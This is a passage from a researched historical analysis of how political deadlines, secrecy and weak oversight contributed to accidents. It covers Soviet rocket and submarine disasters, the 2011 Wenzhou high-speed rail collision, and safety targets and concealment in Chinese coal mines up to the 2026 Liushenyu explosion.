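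Readings in the IAEA report cast doubt on the common claim that the delay caused the xenon buildup that forced the operators to withdraw control rods. The reactivity margin was 13.2 rods at 07:10, 16.8 at 15:20 and 26 at 23:10, so it recovered during the wait. This is expected, because xenon builds up for some hours after a reduction in power and then declines. The margin fell dangerously low only after power collapsed at 00:28. INSAG still listed the long period at half power among the reasons the crew could not reach the planned test level.

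The delay did more obvious harm to staffing. By the time the test began, the specialists who had come for it were tired, and the night shift had fewer experienced operators. According to WISE, three operators from the earlier shifts said in later interviews that the plant had explained the test procedure only to the day and evening crews. One of them, Yuri Tregub, stayed after his shift to help.

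## Political deadlines and secrecy in Soviet rocket and submarine programs

Soviet rocket designers rushed too, but their deadlines often came from the political calendar rather than the monthly plan. Leaders liked to mark May Day or the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November with a success in space. The work was also more secret than nuclear power, so historians rely heavily on diaries and memoirs that appeared after 1985. One of the most important is *Rockets and People* by Boris Chertok, a senior spacecraft designer whose name did not appear in print until 1987. Chertok (2011) warned in it that memoirs are inevitably subjective.

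### The R-16 explosion of October 1960

Mikhail Yangel's design bureau developed the R-16 intercontinental missile. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, commander of the Soviet missile forces, chaired the commission for its first test launch, at the Baikonur range in Kazakhstan. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, Yangel and Nedelin wanted to give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a successful flight before 7 November. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* cites Chertok's recollection that the project was already ahead of schedule.

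Crews fuelled the missile on 23 October with two liquids that ignite on contact. They had no procedure for draining it, and the corrosive propellants would have ruined it for another attempt. Any fault therefore meant repairing a full missile or giving it up. Several faults soon appeared:

- Fuel leaked at more than 140 drops a minute. Managers called this acceptable and assigned a chemical unit to contain it.
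- A faulty control panel burst the wrong membranes, which kept propellant out of the first-stage engine lines. The missile could now stand fuelled for no more than two days.
- Minutes later, explosive charges on the valves of one engine fired by themselves, and a device that distributed electric current failed.

Konstantin Gerchik, the range commander, later said his team had proposed draining the missile but his superiors refused. NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* attributes the refusal to Nedelin. Technicians began replacing the valves and the distributor on the fuelled rocket.

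Safety rules required nonessential staff to leave before fuelling, but about 150 people stayed, including Nedelin and Yangel. Gerchik could not enforce the rules against Nedelin, his superior. On 24 October the Kremlin telephoned Nedelin at least twice. When the crew announced another delay, Nedelin drove to the pad to find out why and sat on a chair 15 to 20 metres from the missile. Many of his subordinates followed him.

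To save time, technicians ran several tests at once. They left a switch that controlled the launch sequence in its post-launch position, and by the time the bunker crew noticed, the batteries were on and the second stage's membranes were open. As someone turned the switch back to zero, it passed the setting that ignited the second-stage engine. The engine fired into the full tank below it at 18:45, about half an hour before the planned launch, while about 250 people were nearby. Yangel survived because he had gone for a cigarette with colleagues, two of whom reportedly hoped to talk him into another delay.

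The official list of 28 October named 74 dead. Another 16 people died later of their injuries, and searchers found two more bodies outside the site, for a total of 92. Russia's Ministry of Emergency Situations still gives 74, plus an unstated number who died in hospital, while The Space Review reports estimates from 60 to 150. The figure of 92 is the best supported because it starts from a list of names.

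Soviet newspapers announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the victims' families to tell the same story. According to The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion*, information about the explosion was public abroad by December 1960. Soviet readers did not learn of it until 1989. The secrecy also endangered survivors, because officials at first refused to tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned them.

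Inside the program, investigators were fairly frank. They blamed the control system's design and the managers' overconfidence, and they recommended more tests and a safer launch sequence. They punished nobody. They also wanted the damaged pad back in use within 15 days and test flights to resume in November.

### Bondarenko and the Apollo 1 fire

Valentin Bondarenko, a 24-year-old trainee cosmonaut, died after a fire in a Moscow pressure chamber on 23 March 1961. According to Moon Hoax Debunked's *14.4 Valentin Bondarenko* (2017), he had removed his medical sensors, cleaned his skin with alcohol-soaked cotton and thrown the cotton away. It landed on an electric heater, and his woollen clothes caught fire in the oxygen-rich air.

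The Soviet defence minister signed a top-secret order to provide for Bondarenko's family. Oberg (1988) notes in *Uncovering Soviet Disasters* that no Soviet book or magazine mentioned a cosmonaut of that name before 1986. A similar fire killed three American astronauts on 27 January 1967 as they rehearsed a launch in the Apollo 1 capsule, which technicians had filled with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure. After a Soviet cosmonaut died that April, NASA head James Webb asked whether more cooperation could have saved the lives both countries had lost, according to Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership*.

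Charles's *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?* considers whether disclosure could have led NASA to choose a nitrogen-oxygen mixture for the cabin, or at least to avoid high-pressure oxygen during the ground test. But NASA already had much of the information it needed. RealClearHistory's *Soviet Fire That Might've Saved Apollo 1* (2017) reports that the capsule's builder, North American Aviation, had advised against tests at high pressure. Scientific American's *Apollo 1* cites similar fatal accidents in the United States as well as abroad.

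NASA did not classify the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel. Disclosure of a trainee's death could have made some difference, since it might have caught managers' attention where laboratory results had not. But NASA had already discounted several warnings and might have discounted this one too.

### The decision to launch Soyuz 1

Vladimir Komarov became the first person to die during a spaceflight when Soyuz 1 crashed on 24 April 1967. In *Fifty years later*, published in The Space Review, the historian Asif Siddiqi reconstructed the flight from recordings and diaries and concluded that the spacecraft was not ready for a crew. All three uncrewed tests had failed. In November 1966 the first craft could not orient itself for re-entry and blew up. In December an explosion destroyed the second on its launch pad. The third returned in February 1967 with a hole burned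 through its heat shield and sank in a lake.

Early in the space race, Soviet designers had followed a rule that a fully successful automated flight should come before a crewed one. But no cosmonaut had flown since March 1965, and NASA had completed ten crewed Gemini missions in the meantime. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and Dmitry Ustinov, who oversaw the space program for the party, wanted a flight, and May Day was approaching.

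Vasily Mishin, who ran the design bureau after Sergei Korolev's death in 1966, asked the makers of each system whether they were ready. Most recommended flying a crew. Ivan Prudnikov, a department head at the bureau, objected that engineers had not tested the new heat shield enough. Two generals also objected to the launch at different stages, but the majority outvoted all three men.

On 14 April engineers reported at least 101 anomalies in Soyuz 1 and its sister ship, according to The Space Review. The next day Nikolai Kamanin, the head of cosmonaut training, wrote in his diary that he was not fully confident of success but had no "sufficiently weighty grounds" to object. He put the burden of proof on the doubters, as NASA managers later did before the Challenger launch.

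One of Soyuz 1's solar panels failed to open in orbit, and two orientation systems malfunctioned. Controllers cancelled the launch of Soyuz 2, which was supposed to dock with Komarov's ship the next day. Komarov then lined up the ship by hand and fired the braking engine correctly, but he died because of a separate fault in the parachutes.

A small parachute was supposed to pull the main one out of its container. Investigators concluded that air pressure in the cabin had squeezed the container inwards once its lid opened to the thin air outside. This jammed the main parachute too tightly for the small one to pull it free. The reserve parachute then tangled with the small one and never filled. The capsule hit the ground at about 144 kilometres an hour.

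According to The Space Review, the fault did not appear on the earlier flights because two of the craft never reached the landing stage and the hole in the third had equalized the pressure. At least four drop tests had also gone well. None of the objectors mentioned the parachute, so listening to them would have helped only by delaying the launch. Another uncrewed flight with an intact capsule would probably have exposed the fault, which shows how a rule requiring one clean test can protect a crew even from dangers nobody has foreseen.

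Chertok reported that some engineers had a different explanation, in which factory workers left the parachute containers uncovered while baking the heat-resistant coating onto the capsules, and resin made the inner walls rough and sticky. Some of the workers angrily denied this, and Mishin believed for years that someone had packed the parachute badly. If either the official explanation or the resin explanation is right, Soyuz 2 would have crashed too, so the broken solar panel probably saved its three cosmonauts.

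The commission ordered a larger, conical container with polished walls, which would have reduced the danger under either explanation. Officials dismissed the parachute designer, Fyodor Tkachev, in 1968 after two more parachute failures in tests, although Chertok's version cleared his organization of blame for Komarov's death. Siddiqi could not determine whether later tests quietly took the factory fault into account.

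### The story of Gagarin's memorandum

In a more dramatic version, Soviet officials knew the flight was doomed and suppressed a warning. *Starman*, by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony, describes a ten-page memorandum from Yuri Gagarin, the first man in space and Komarov's backup. IFLScience's *The Man Who Fell From Space* repeats the book's claim that Gagarin and senior technicians had found 203 structural problems. According to this version, nobody dared show the memorandum to Brezhnev, and officials punished those who had read it.

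The story depends on Venyamin Russayev, a former KGB officer whom space historians had not heard of. In Gizmodo's *What really happened to cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov, who died crashing to Earth*, Siddiqi rebutted several related claims. He said, for example, that there was no video phone for a tearful farewell and that Komarov never told the ground he was about to die. But he did not address the memorandum. In SpaceNews, the book's authors defended their account and conceded that the book probably contained mistakes.

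Other evidence makes the story less likely. Mishin's notes show Komarov pressing for crewed flights as soon as possible, and Chertok heard similar impatience from Gagarin, according to Air & Space's *The First Fatal Spaceflight*. The top leaders were also in contact with the program. Mishin telephoned Ustinov and Brezhnev on the day engineers reported the 101 anomalies, and Ustinov expressed some anxiety. A memorandum could still exist in an archive, but the documented objections came up in official meetings, where managers heard them and voted to go ahead.

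### The N1 and its untested first stage

The Soviet Union built the N1 to carry cosmonauts to the Moon. Its first stage had 30 engines, and Korolev decided not to build a stand for firing the complete stage before launch. This saved time and money, which were short because Soviet leaders had approved a Moon landing only in 1964, three years after the Americans. Korolev overruled his deputy for testing, Leonid Voskresensky, who had argued strongly for a stand.

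Engineers could not test-fire each engine before flight because the early engines had valves that worked only once. Instead, testers fired two engines from each batch of six and installed the other four if both performed well. This could catch a fault that affected the whole batch, but not one confined to an untested engine. If each engine independently had a 5 percent chance of an undetected flaw, the chance of at least one flawed engine among 30 would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent. The rocket could lose a few engines and keep flying, but only if a failing engine did not damage its neighbours.

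All four launches of the N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, failed while the first stage was still firing, between February 1969 and November 1972. The fires, roll and pressure surges in the pipes came partly from interactions between the engines, which single-engine tests could not reproduce. NASA fired complete first stages of its Moon rocket, the Saturn V, on the ground and never lost one in flight. By the time the government stopped the N1 program in 1974, Soviet engineers had developed engines that they could test and then fly.

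The state kept the program secret until 1989. The designers knew they had skipped the test, but secrecy protected that decision from outside criticism. In the United States, Congress and the press could ask NASA why it was or was not spending money on a test stand.

### Blaming the launch crew at Plesetsk

On 18 March 1980 a Vostok rocket exploded while soldiers were fuelling it at Plesetsk, a military launch site in northern Russia. RussianSpaceWeb's *Site 43 for Soyuz rockets in Plesetsk* gives the time as 20:01. The Soviet Union first disclosed the accident in 1989, when officials told visiting journalists that 45 people had died at the scene and five later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Space Accident Told*.

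Investigators concluded that the ground crew had broken fire safety rules. Fifteen months later, on 23 June 1981, another crew at Plesetsk narrowly avoided a similar explosion. RussianSpaceWeb reports that the new inquiry traced the danger to a valve whose materials could react explosively with hydrogen peroxide, one of the liquids on board. According to a Fourmilab review of his memoirs, Chertok blamed the first explosion on the use of the wrong solder and put the death toll at 48. Both explanations point to a manufacturing fault that the crew could not have seen.

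The official explanation at Plesetsk, like the one at Chernobyl, blamed people who had worked with a dangerous component, and it left the danger in place. The motive is less clear than at Chernobyl. The fire may have destroyed the evidence and many of the crew were dead, so investigators could have reached the wrong conclusion honestly. But the crew's deaths also made it easier for a factory to escape suspicion.

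### K-19 and the Kursk

K-19 was one of the first Soviet nuclear submarines to carry ballistic missiles. The navy accepted it in November 1960, just as American submarines with Polaris missiles began their patrols. On 4 July 1961, while K-19 was in the North Atlantic, one of its two reactors lost cooling water. By most accounts, the reactor had no permanent backup cooling system, so sailors welded together a makeshift one beside the reactor. Eight of them died of radiation sickness within about three weeks, and others died later.

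The navy swore the crew to secrecy, and the Soviet press did not publish their story until 1990. Doctors reportedly recorded some of the radiation illness as a nervous disorder. That would have made it harder for the survivors to get proper treatment or a pension, and for other crews to learn how dangerous the repair had been.

On 12 August 2000, nine years after the Soviet Union broke up, the submarine Kursk sank during an exercise in the Barents Sea, killing all 118 men aboard. Russian investigators found that hydrogen peroxide leaked from a practice torpedo and exploded, and that the fire set off other torpedoes about two minutes later. A peroxide torpedo had already killed 13 men on the British submarine HMS Sidon in 1955, after which the British navy abandoned the type.

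The navy did not declare an emergency until about 12 hours after the explosions aboard the Kursk and did not tell the public until 14 August. Officials gave the wrong date for the accident, claimed to be in contact with the crew and suggested that a foreign submarine had hit the Kursk. They accepted British and Norwegian help only on 16 August.

Concealment was much harder than in 1961. Norwegian seismologists had recorded the explosions, relatives confronted officials on camera, and a Russian newspaper paid an officer for the crew list. In 2002 the prosecutor general published the torpedo finding and described failures in the navy, but charged nobody.

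Twenty-three men in the stern survived the explosions. Investigators believed they lived for eight hours at most, which would mean they died before the navy raised the alarm. The later refusal of foreign help therefore probably caused no deaths, although nobody knew that at the time. A faster alarm would have given rescuers a small chance of saving them.

### Where politics changed the outcome

Politics was decisive in the R-16 and Soyuz 1 disasters. New missiles often exploded in every country, and the R-16 might well have done so without any deadline. But far fewer people would have died if the range commander had been able to send a marshal away from the pad. Soyuz 1 had a design fault that nobody suspected, and an uncrewed test would have exposed it with the loss of only a capsule. Komarov was aboard largely because of political deadlines and the race with NASA.

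Immature technology is enough to explain the fire that killed Bondarenko, since American engineers made a similar mistake six years later with more information. It also explains much of the N1's failure. The N1 program skipped the full test because it started late and had a small budget. Those were political choices, but a democracy could have made them too. An old, dangerous torpedo and a poorly funded navy are enough to explain the explosion on the Kursk. Secrecy mainly affected the rescue and the families.

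The available evidence does not establish what caused the K-19 and Plesetsk accidents. Haste at the shipyard may have caused the leak on K-19, but early naval reactors were unreliable anyway. For Plesetsk, it would help to know whether anyone had reported trouble with the peroxide equipment before March 1980, and whether the first investigators tested it.

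## The Wenzhou train collision of 2011 and what followed

On the evening of 23 July 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, a city on China's east coast. The collision killed 40 people and injured 172. High-speed rail had brought the Chinese government prestige, as spaceflight had for the Soviet Union, and managers of both programs had hurried. But in China, passengers and passers-by had phones with cameras, and the government published a detailed report within six months.

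### Two late trains in a thunderstorm

The two trains, D3115 from Hangzhou and D301 from Beijing, were both running late on their way to Fuzhou. In *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents*, Li, Tang and colleagues reconstructed the evening from the official report, ministry documents and interviews with railway experts. Severe lightning struck the area between 19:27 and 19:34. It blew a fuse in the LKD2-T1, a signalling unit at Wenzhou South station that kept track of which sections of line had trains on them.

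According to Railway Gazette, a station technician noticed three faulty signals but missed a fourth, which wrongly showed green. The dispatcher, Zhang Hua, knew about the faults the technician had found. He sent train D3115 out of Yongjia, the station before Wenzhou South, and told its driver, He Li, to proceed by sight at under 20 kilometres an hour if he met red lights.

The faulty signalling then triggered D3115's automatic brakes, and He Li could not get the train moving again for more than seven minutes. He called the dispatcher six times, and the station operator called him three times, but none of the calls connected. The equipment could not detect the train on that section, so the control centre's display showed the track as clear.

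Meanwhile, Zhang let D301 leave Yongjia at normal speed without warning its driver, Pan Yiheng, about the signal trouble. At about 20:29 D3115 started to move, reached a working section and reappeared on the display. Staff tried to radio Pan, but less than a minute later D301 hit D3115 at 99 kilometres an hour, although Pan had seen the train ahead and braked. Several coaches fell off the viaduct.

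Zhang was working a 12-hour shift. In the minutes before he sent D301, he handled eight other trains and checked the state of several stations. Li and colleagues also found that the rules gave both the dispatcher and the station operator authority over D3115, an overlap they say the official report missed. The driver of D3115 thought he answered to the dispatcher on a stretch where the station operator was responsible.

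### Why the signal stayed green

A fail-safe device leaves a system in a harmless state when it breaks. Railway signals have traditionally worked this way. In a track circuit, a small current runs through the rails of one section to a relay. A train's wheels and axles short-circuit the current, the relay drops, and the signal turns red. A broken wire or a dead battery also cuts off the current and turns the signal red, so these faults delay trains but do not make an occupied section appear clear.

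The unit at Wenzhou South lacked this protection. Once the fuse had blown, the unit should have treated the track as occupied. Railway Gazette reported that An Lusheng, the new head of the Shanghai Railway Bureau, told investigators that a signal "failed to turn a green light to red". This would happen if the unit kept using its last reading from before the fault, when the track was empty.

Li and colleagues report that the unit was rated SIL4, the strictest of four safety levels in international standards. Equipment at this level should fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years of continuous use. Beijing Review (2011) reports that the Wenzhou unit had been in use only since September 2009. A single early failure could be chance, but a design in which one blown fuse can leave a signal green could meet the standard only if fuses almost never blew.

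Two days after the crash, Xinhua, the state news agency, asked in an article carried by Zhengzhou Evening News how the accident had got past three lines of defence: lightning protection, the automatic system that keeps trains apart, and the staff. The staff were a weaker backup than this suggests, because their display took its information from the equipment that had failed. Zhang also believed the system was fail-safe. Like the operators at Chernobyl, he relied on a safety system in which the designers had left a dangerous fault.

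### The Railway Ministry and its deadlines

The Beijing institute that designed the unit belonged to the state-owned China Railway Signal & Communication Corporation (CRSC), as did the company that manufactured it. CRSC was also the line's main signalling contractor, so it was supposed to supervise its own subsidiary. According to Han Qiao, a Beijing journalist who summarized the official report for foreign readers, the institute never set up a formal development team or tested the finished system thoroughly. Han also wrote that CRSC did not oversee the work properly and that the Ministry of Railways allowed the unit into service before it had been sufficiently tested.

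The ministry built the lines, ran the trains through 18 regional bureaus, wrote the technical rules and supervised compliance. An official who held up equipment for more tests was therefore delaying his own ministry's project. In *Application of CAST and STPA to railroad safety in China*, a 2012 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Dong found that the ministry and its subsidiaries had not analysed hazards systematically, had worded safety requirements vaguely and had not really enforced them. Dong recommended a professional train safety authority at the highest level.

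The ministry planned 30,000 kilometres of new railway of all kinds and 2.8 trillion yuan of investment for 2011 to 2015, according to Zhengzhou Evening News (2011). The newspaper quoted experts who thought the ministry's automatic system for keeping trains apart was immature and still depended on human operators. One unnamed insider recalled that trains on the new Beijing–Shanghai line had already stopped several times, and blamed the software. These stoppages may have been precursors to the crash, but the insider gave this explanation after it happened.

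Liu Zhijun, the minister behind the expansion, lost his post in February 2011 because of a corruption investigation. The official report later held him responsible for raising the Wenzhou line's operating speed and shortening its construction schedule, which cut short the safety inspections. Corruption may have influenced who won contracts, but the reported findings on the signalling unit concern missing tests and supervision.

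China also had economic reasons to hurry. Yang and Cao point out in *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?* (2012) that railway construction had lagged behind the economy since 1978 and that the network struggled to meet basic demand, so a democratic government might have built quickly too. The ministry's control over its own inspections was a more political weakness, because nobody outside it had both the knowledge and the authority to delay an opening.

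### Buried wreckage and a public outcry

The ministry declared the line ready to reopen by 19:00 on 24 July, less than a day after the crash. Workers had already dug a pit under the viaduct and pushed the front car of D301 and other wreckage into it. Photographs of this spread on the microblogging service Weibo, and many users accused officials of destroying evidence. Rescuers found a two-year-old girl alive 21 hours after the crash, after news reports had said the search was over.

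The ministry's spokesman, Wang Yongping, told reporters that workers had buried the car to make room for the rescue. He said he believed this explanation whether or not the reporters did, and the remark became a national joke. A railway employee gave the same reason in Zhengzhou Evening News, and said that workers had also buried wreckage after a crash on the Jiaoji line in 2008, after investigators had collected evidence. Zhengzhou Daily (2011) reported that workers at Wenzhou dug up the car, by then in many pieces, on the night of 26 July, and that trucks took it to a depot.

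The Communist Party's propaganda department reportedly told news organizations not to send reporters to the scene or question the official account, and to emphasize love in the face of tragedy. Many journalists ignored the instructions. A presenter on state television asked viewers whether China could have safe trains and accidents that did not end with a hurried burial. On 29 July a stricter order allowed only positive news and official statements. *The Beijing News* dropped nine pages and the *21st Century Business Herald* dropped twelve, but *The Economic Observer* published an eight-page investigation the next day.

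The authorities also tried to limit lawsuits. Wenzhou's lawyers' association told its members not to take the families' cases because the accident was sensitive for "social stability". The city's judicial bureau later apologized for the statement and said it had not approved the wording. Officials tentatively agreed with some families on 500,000 yuan for each death, then raised the amount to 915,000 on 29 July after hearing objections and reviewing the law.

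### How the official explanation changed

The ministry first blamed an equipment failure caused by lightning, Zhengzhou Evening News reported on 25 July. Three days later An told investigators about the design flaw, and the design institute apologized. On 4 August a spokesman for the State Administration of Work Safety ruled out a natural disaster.

The State Council, China's cabinet, had promised findings in September, but the work safety agency did not publish the report until 28 December. The report ran to 36,000 words and included a detailed section on penalties, according to *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (Xin, 2011), an article in the state newspaper *China Daily*. Investigators blamed serious design flaws in the control equipment, poor safety management and a poor response to the failure. They cleared both drivers and found that the trains had been in working order.

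In their report, investigators held 54 people responsible, from station staff to the former minister. They assigned the main leadership responsibility to Liu and Zhang Shuguang, the ministry's former deputy chief engineer. They also blamed CRSC's general manager, Ma Cheng, who had died of a heart attack in August during a safety inspection. The Shanghai bureau's three top officials had already been dismissed, as Shine's *Green light that signaled disaster for bullet trains* reported. Judicial authorities were still investigating whether any of the officials had committed crimes.

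This was far more candid than the account Soviet officials gave after Chernobyl, since it named the designers and their superiors and explained the fault. It still protected the leadership in some ways. Liu was already in disgrace, so blaming him did the government little harm. Investigators also accepted that local officials had followed past practice in burying wreckage and had stopped before burying vital evidence. Railway Gazette noted that the report discussed whether rapid construction had contributed to the faults but did not say whether similar problems had been found elsewhere. But Xin reported that the ministry had recalled all the flawed equipment and modified the controls on two other lines.

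### Publicity or pressure from the top

China's leaders had their own reasons to act, because a second collision would have embarrassed them and damaged their hopes of exporting high-speed rail technology. They had removed Liu five months before the crash, and his successor, Sheng Guangzu, had announced in April that the fastest trains would slow from 350 to 300 kilometres an hour. On 27 July Premier Wen Jiabao chaired a State Council meeting on the accident. The State Council Work Safety Commission's notice to provincial governments, *国务院安委会关于认真贯彻落实国务院第165次常务会议精神进一步加强安全生产工作的通知* (2011), treated the crash as one of several serious accidents that month that had exposed failures in prevention and supervision across industry.

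The Jiaoji crash of 2008, which happened before Weibo existed, killed 72 people and injured 416. Although more people died than at Wenzhou, there was no similar change of course. Liu remained minister, and the expansion continued. The comparison is loose because the Jiaoji crash happened on a conventional line and had different causes.

Chinese leaders would probably have ordered the signalling repaired even without publicity, but publicity seems to have largely determined how much the public learned. The Soviet government had fixed the RBMK's control rods while misleading its citizens about them. Chinese officials would have found it difficult to do the same by 28 July, because photographs of the buried car were everywhere and blaming lightning did not explain why nobody had stopped the second train. They disclosed the design flaw that day and tightened the press ban the next. They seem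 to have wanted to correct the fault without letting journalists investigate who had caused it.

Partial disclosure also did harm. In a 2019 study of communication after the crash, Zhang Tao of Henan University found that fragments of information from many sources fed rumours, which hampered the rescue and the inquiry and damaged the government's credibility. He proposed full-time spokespeople and an open, anonymous system for reporting accidents.

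### The network after 2011

In August 2011 the government suspended approvals of new high-speed lines and cut speeds, including from 250 to 200 kilometres an hour on second-tier services. Lower speeds gave drivers more room to stop but did not remove the signalling fault. Inspectors began a two-month review of the whole network. Yang and Cao listed further changes made by May 2012, including more safety checks, a review of construction plans and stronger emergency procedures.

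Construction slowed because of debt as well as safety concerns. The ministry's debts had reached 2.1 trillion yuan by June 2011, almost 50 percent more than at the end of 2009, and the crash made lenders doubt that it could repay them. The ministry planned to cut rail investment by 15 percent in 2012, to 400 billion yuan. The State Council continued to call high-speed rail "the right path".

In March 2013 China's legislature approved a plan to abolish the ministry. A new National Railway Administration, under the Ministry of Transport, took over safety regulation, and a state company, China Railway Corporation, took over the trains, the tracks and the debt. Debt and corruption probably influenced this decision as much as the crash did. Sheng became head of the company, and Lu Dongfu, a former deputy minister whom the Wenzhou report had cited, became head of the regulator. The reform separated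 inspection from operation, but both organizations still answered to the State Council, which also approved the construction plans.

The network grew rapidly after that. Li and colleagues report that it was 19,000 kilometres long at the end of 2015, with more than 1.1 billion trips. By late 2025 it made up about two-thirds of the world's high-speed track and carried over 2 billion passengers a year. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *2023年铁道统计公报* reports 3.855 billion passengers on all Chinese railways in 2023, more than twice as many as in 2022, when pandemic restrictions limited travel.

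As of November 2025, Wenzhou was the only accident on the high-speed network that had killed many passengers. In June 2022 a train derailed in Guizhou province after hitting a landslide, killing the driver and injuring eight people. Even if traffic had stayed at its 2015 level, passengers would have made 11 billion trips in ten years. A record of few accidents should be interpreted with caution, but officials could hardly hide a crash with hundreds of passengers aboard.

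The improvement came without free elections or a free press, so authoritarian rule alone cannot explain why the ministry installed a badly tested unit in 2009. Engineers had gained experience, the system had more money, and inspectors no longer worked for the organization that ran the trains. These changes overlapped, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A public record of near-misses and signal failures would help, because such events are far more common than crashes. Zhang was still proposing an open reporting system eight years after Wenzhou, which suggests that China did not yet have an adequate one.

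## How safety targets and campaigns work in Chinese coal mines and at the port of Tianjin

The Ministry of Railways inspected its own trains, but Chinese coal mines have outside inspectors at county, city, provincial and national level. Since 2004, officials have also risked their promotions if too many people die in accidents. By the official count, coal mining deaths fell from about 7,000 in 2002 to a few hundred a year. But on 22 May 2026, a gas explosion killed at least 82 people at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi province, where the owners had hidden some of the tunnels from inspectors.

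### What a local official is rewarded for

The party committee one level up appoints each Chinese county or city leader and judges him mainly on economic growth and public order. In a coal district, most of the growth may come from mines. In the first quarter of 2026, Shanxi's coal industry grew by 11.2 percent and the provincial economy by 4.2 percent. After inspectors halted many mines in June, growth for the first half was only 2.1 percent (李, 2026, *6月产量减少超3成，上半年山西煤炭工业零增长*). An official who closes a dangerous mine therefore damages his record. He has the same problem as the Soviet factory director in the multitask model, because his superiors can measure output more easily than safety.

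In 2004 China's central government gave each province a set of "death ceilings", one for each category of accident, according to the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017). Officials whose province exceeded a ceiling would find it harder to win promotion. Some provinces applied a similar rule to their city officials.

A yearly death count depends partly on luck. Suppose a province has a ceiling of 100 deaths a year and averages 95. If the deaths are independent, the actual number will typically vary by about 10 (the square root of 95), and the province will exceed its ceiling in more than one year in four. To be 95 percent sure of staying within it, officials would have to lower the average to about 85. Real totals vary even more, since one explosion can kill dozens.

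An official who is close to the ceiling in November has no time to rebuild a mine's ventilation before the year ends, but he can close mines until January or leave deaths out of the count. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) tests for such manipulation by comparing reported deaths with the ceilings. If officials reported honestly, about as many provinces should finish slightly above a ceiling as slightly below it. The paper finds a sharp break at the ceiling in every category of accident. Closing mines late in the year could explain a little of this, but nobody can control fatal accidents precisely enough to produce such a sharp break, so altered reporting is the more likely cause.

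The same study found that accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives. Safety may have improved more there because city officials are closer to the mines and can do more about them. But more officials may also have had a reason to hide deaths, and reported deaths alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Mine owners and their friends in government

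Local officials and businesses can also have private reasons to protect each other. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) compared listed Chinese companies with and without political connections, counting a company as connected if one of its top executives had held a high-level government post. From 2008 to 2013, connected companies had 0.084 workplace deaths a year per 1,000 employees and the others had 0.024, according to NBER's summary of the research, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*. At those rates, a company with 10,000 workers would have a death about every 14 months if it was connected and about every four years if it was not.

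Fisman and Wang found that the death rate at connected companies was two to three times as high as at other companies, even after adjusting for differences in how dangerous their work was. The pattern held when they followed the same company over time. In years without a death, inspectors reported fewer major violations at connected companies. They concluded that connections probably help a company avoid the cost of safety measures rather than escape punishment after an accident. The gap was smaller in provinces where a safety regulator's promotion depended on meeting safety targets.

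This is fairly good evidence of a real difference in safety. Concealment would probably make the measured gap too small, since a company with connections in government should find it easier to hide a death. But the sample consists of listed companies, which are larger and more visible than most private mines.

Ruixue Jia and Huihua Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, studied who should regulate mines. Local regulators know more about nearby mines but can more easily collude with their owners. China's central government handed much of its control over coal mines to the provinces in the late 1990s, then rebuilt central supervision from 2000. Jia and Nie found higher death rates under provincial control, especially where collusion was easier. Concealment would tend to hide the effect here too, because provincial officials had more reason than central ones to underreport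 deaths. Coal prices and other conditions also changed in those years, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

### The campaign after the Liushenyu explosion

Chinese leaders often respond to a disaster with campaign enforcement, a short, intense drive of inspections, closures and punishments. After the Liushenyu explosion, Shanxi went from a crackdown to a push for more coal in about four months.

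Liushenyu had already been the target of a campaign against hidden mine workings. The national mine safety agency began the campaign in 2023, and a State Council committee issued "hard measures" in 2024, according to HK01's *山西煤礦爆炸釀82死 調查揭「陰陽圖紙、通報人數不準」等黑幕*, which reprinted a Xinhua investigation. Regulators penalized Liushenyu at least five times in five years, including a fine for hidden workings in 2025. They had also posted safety supervisors to the company, but the owners kept mining illegally.

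Reuters' *Hidden tunnels, fake doors* describes a coal mine that kept two sets of plans and two surveillance systems, one of each for inspectors. Workers made doors from wire mesh and plastic sacks, sprayed them with mortar to resemble rock, and shut them when someone outside warned of a visit. Coal mined behind the doors was untaxed and left out of official output. On the night of an explosion at the mine, the entry log showed 124 people underground, but there were 247. Many of those missing from the log had no location trackers, which made them harder to find.

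Mine managers also seem to have known when inspectors were coming. One miner told a Chinese news outlet that the company usually heard about an inspection the day before and sealed off the unapproved workings overnight. Another said that on the day of the explosion, managers announced that the "eighth division" would visit the next day, according to United Daily News. Beijing News' *涉留神峪煤矿事故 国家矿山安全监察局山西局监察执法八处2人被查* (2026) reported that in July, anti-corruption investigators opened cases against two officials of the eighth enforcement division of the national agency's Shanxi bureau. The investigators did not publish details, so it is unclear whether anyone in the division leaked the visit or gave normal notice.

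The order for a new campaign reached every county in Shanxi within two days. At a meeting on 24 May that local officials joined by video, provincial leaders called for checks on hidden workings, faked monitoring, unclear headcounts and illegal subcontracting, according to HK01's *山西礦難82死｜山西要求嚴查煤礦安全*. Most of these checks repeated the 2024 measures. The leaders also told officials to look for dangers in chemical plants, fireworks, tall buildings and tourism. The Associated Press' *Rescuers race to find survivors after a deadly Chinese coal mine blast* (2026) describes the plan for coal as a "comprehensive, blanket" inspection.

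Punishments followed at each level of government. By 27 May the State Council had set up an investigation team under the Ministry of Emergency Management, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council sets up team to investigate Shanxi coal mine explosion* (2026). Authorities then opened cases against many of the officials responsible for supervision:

- Zhao Yongjin, the county's party chief, who had inspected the mine a few months earlier, according to Zhang (2026), in *In China’s coal country, party chief called to account*
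- three county officials who managed emergencies and enforced the rules, named in Global Times' *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation* (2026)
- Zhang Heping, deputy head of Shanxi's emergency management department, the subject of Liang (2026), in *Chinese safety official investigated over deadly Liushenyu Coal Mine blast*
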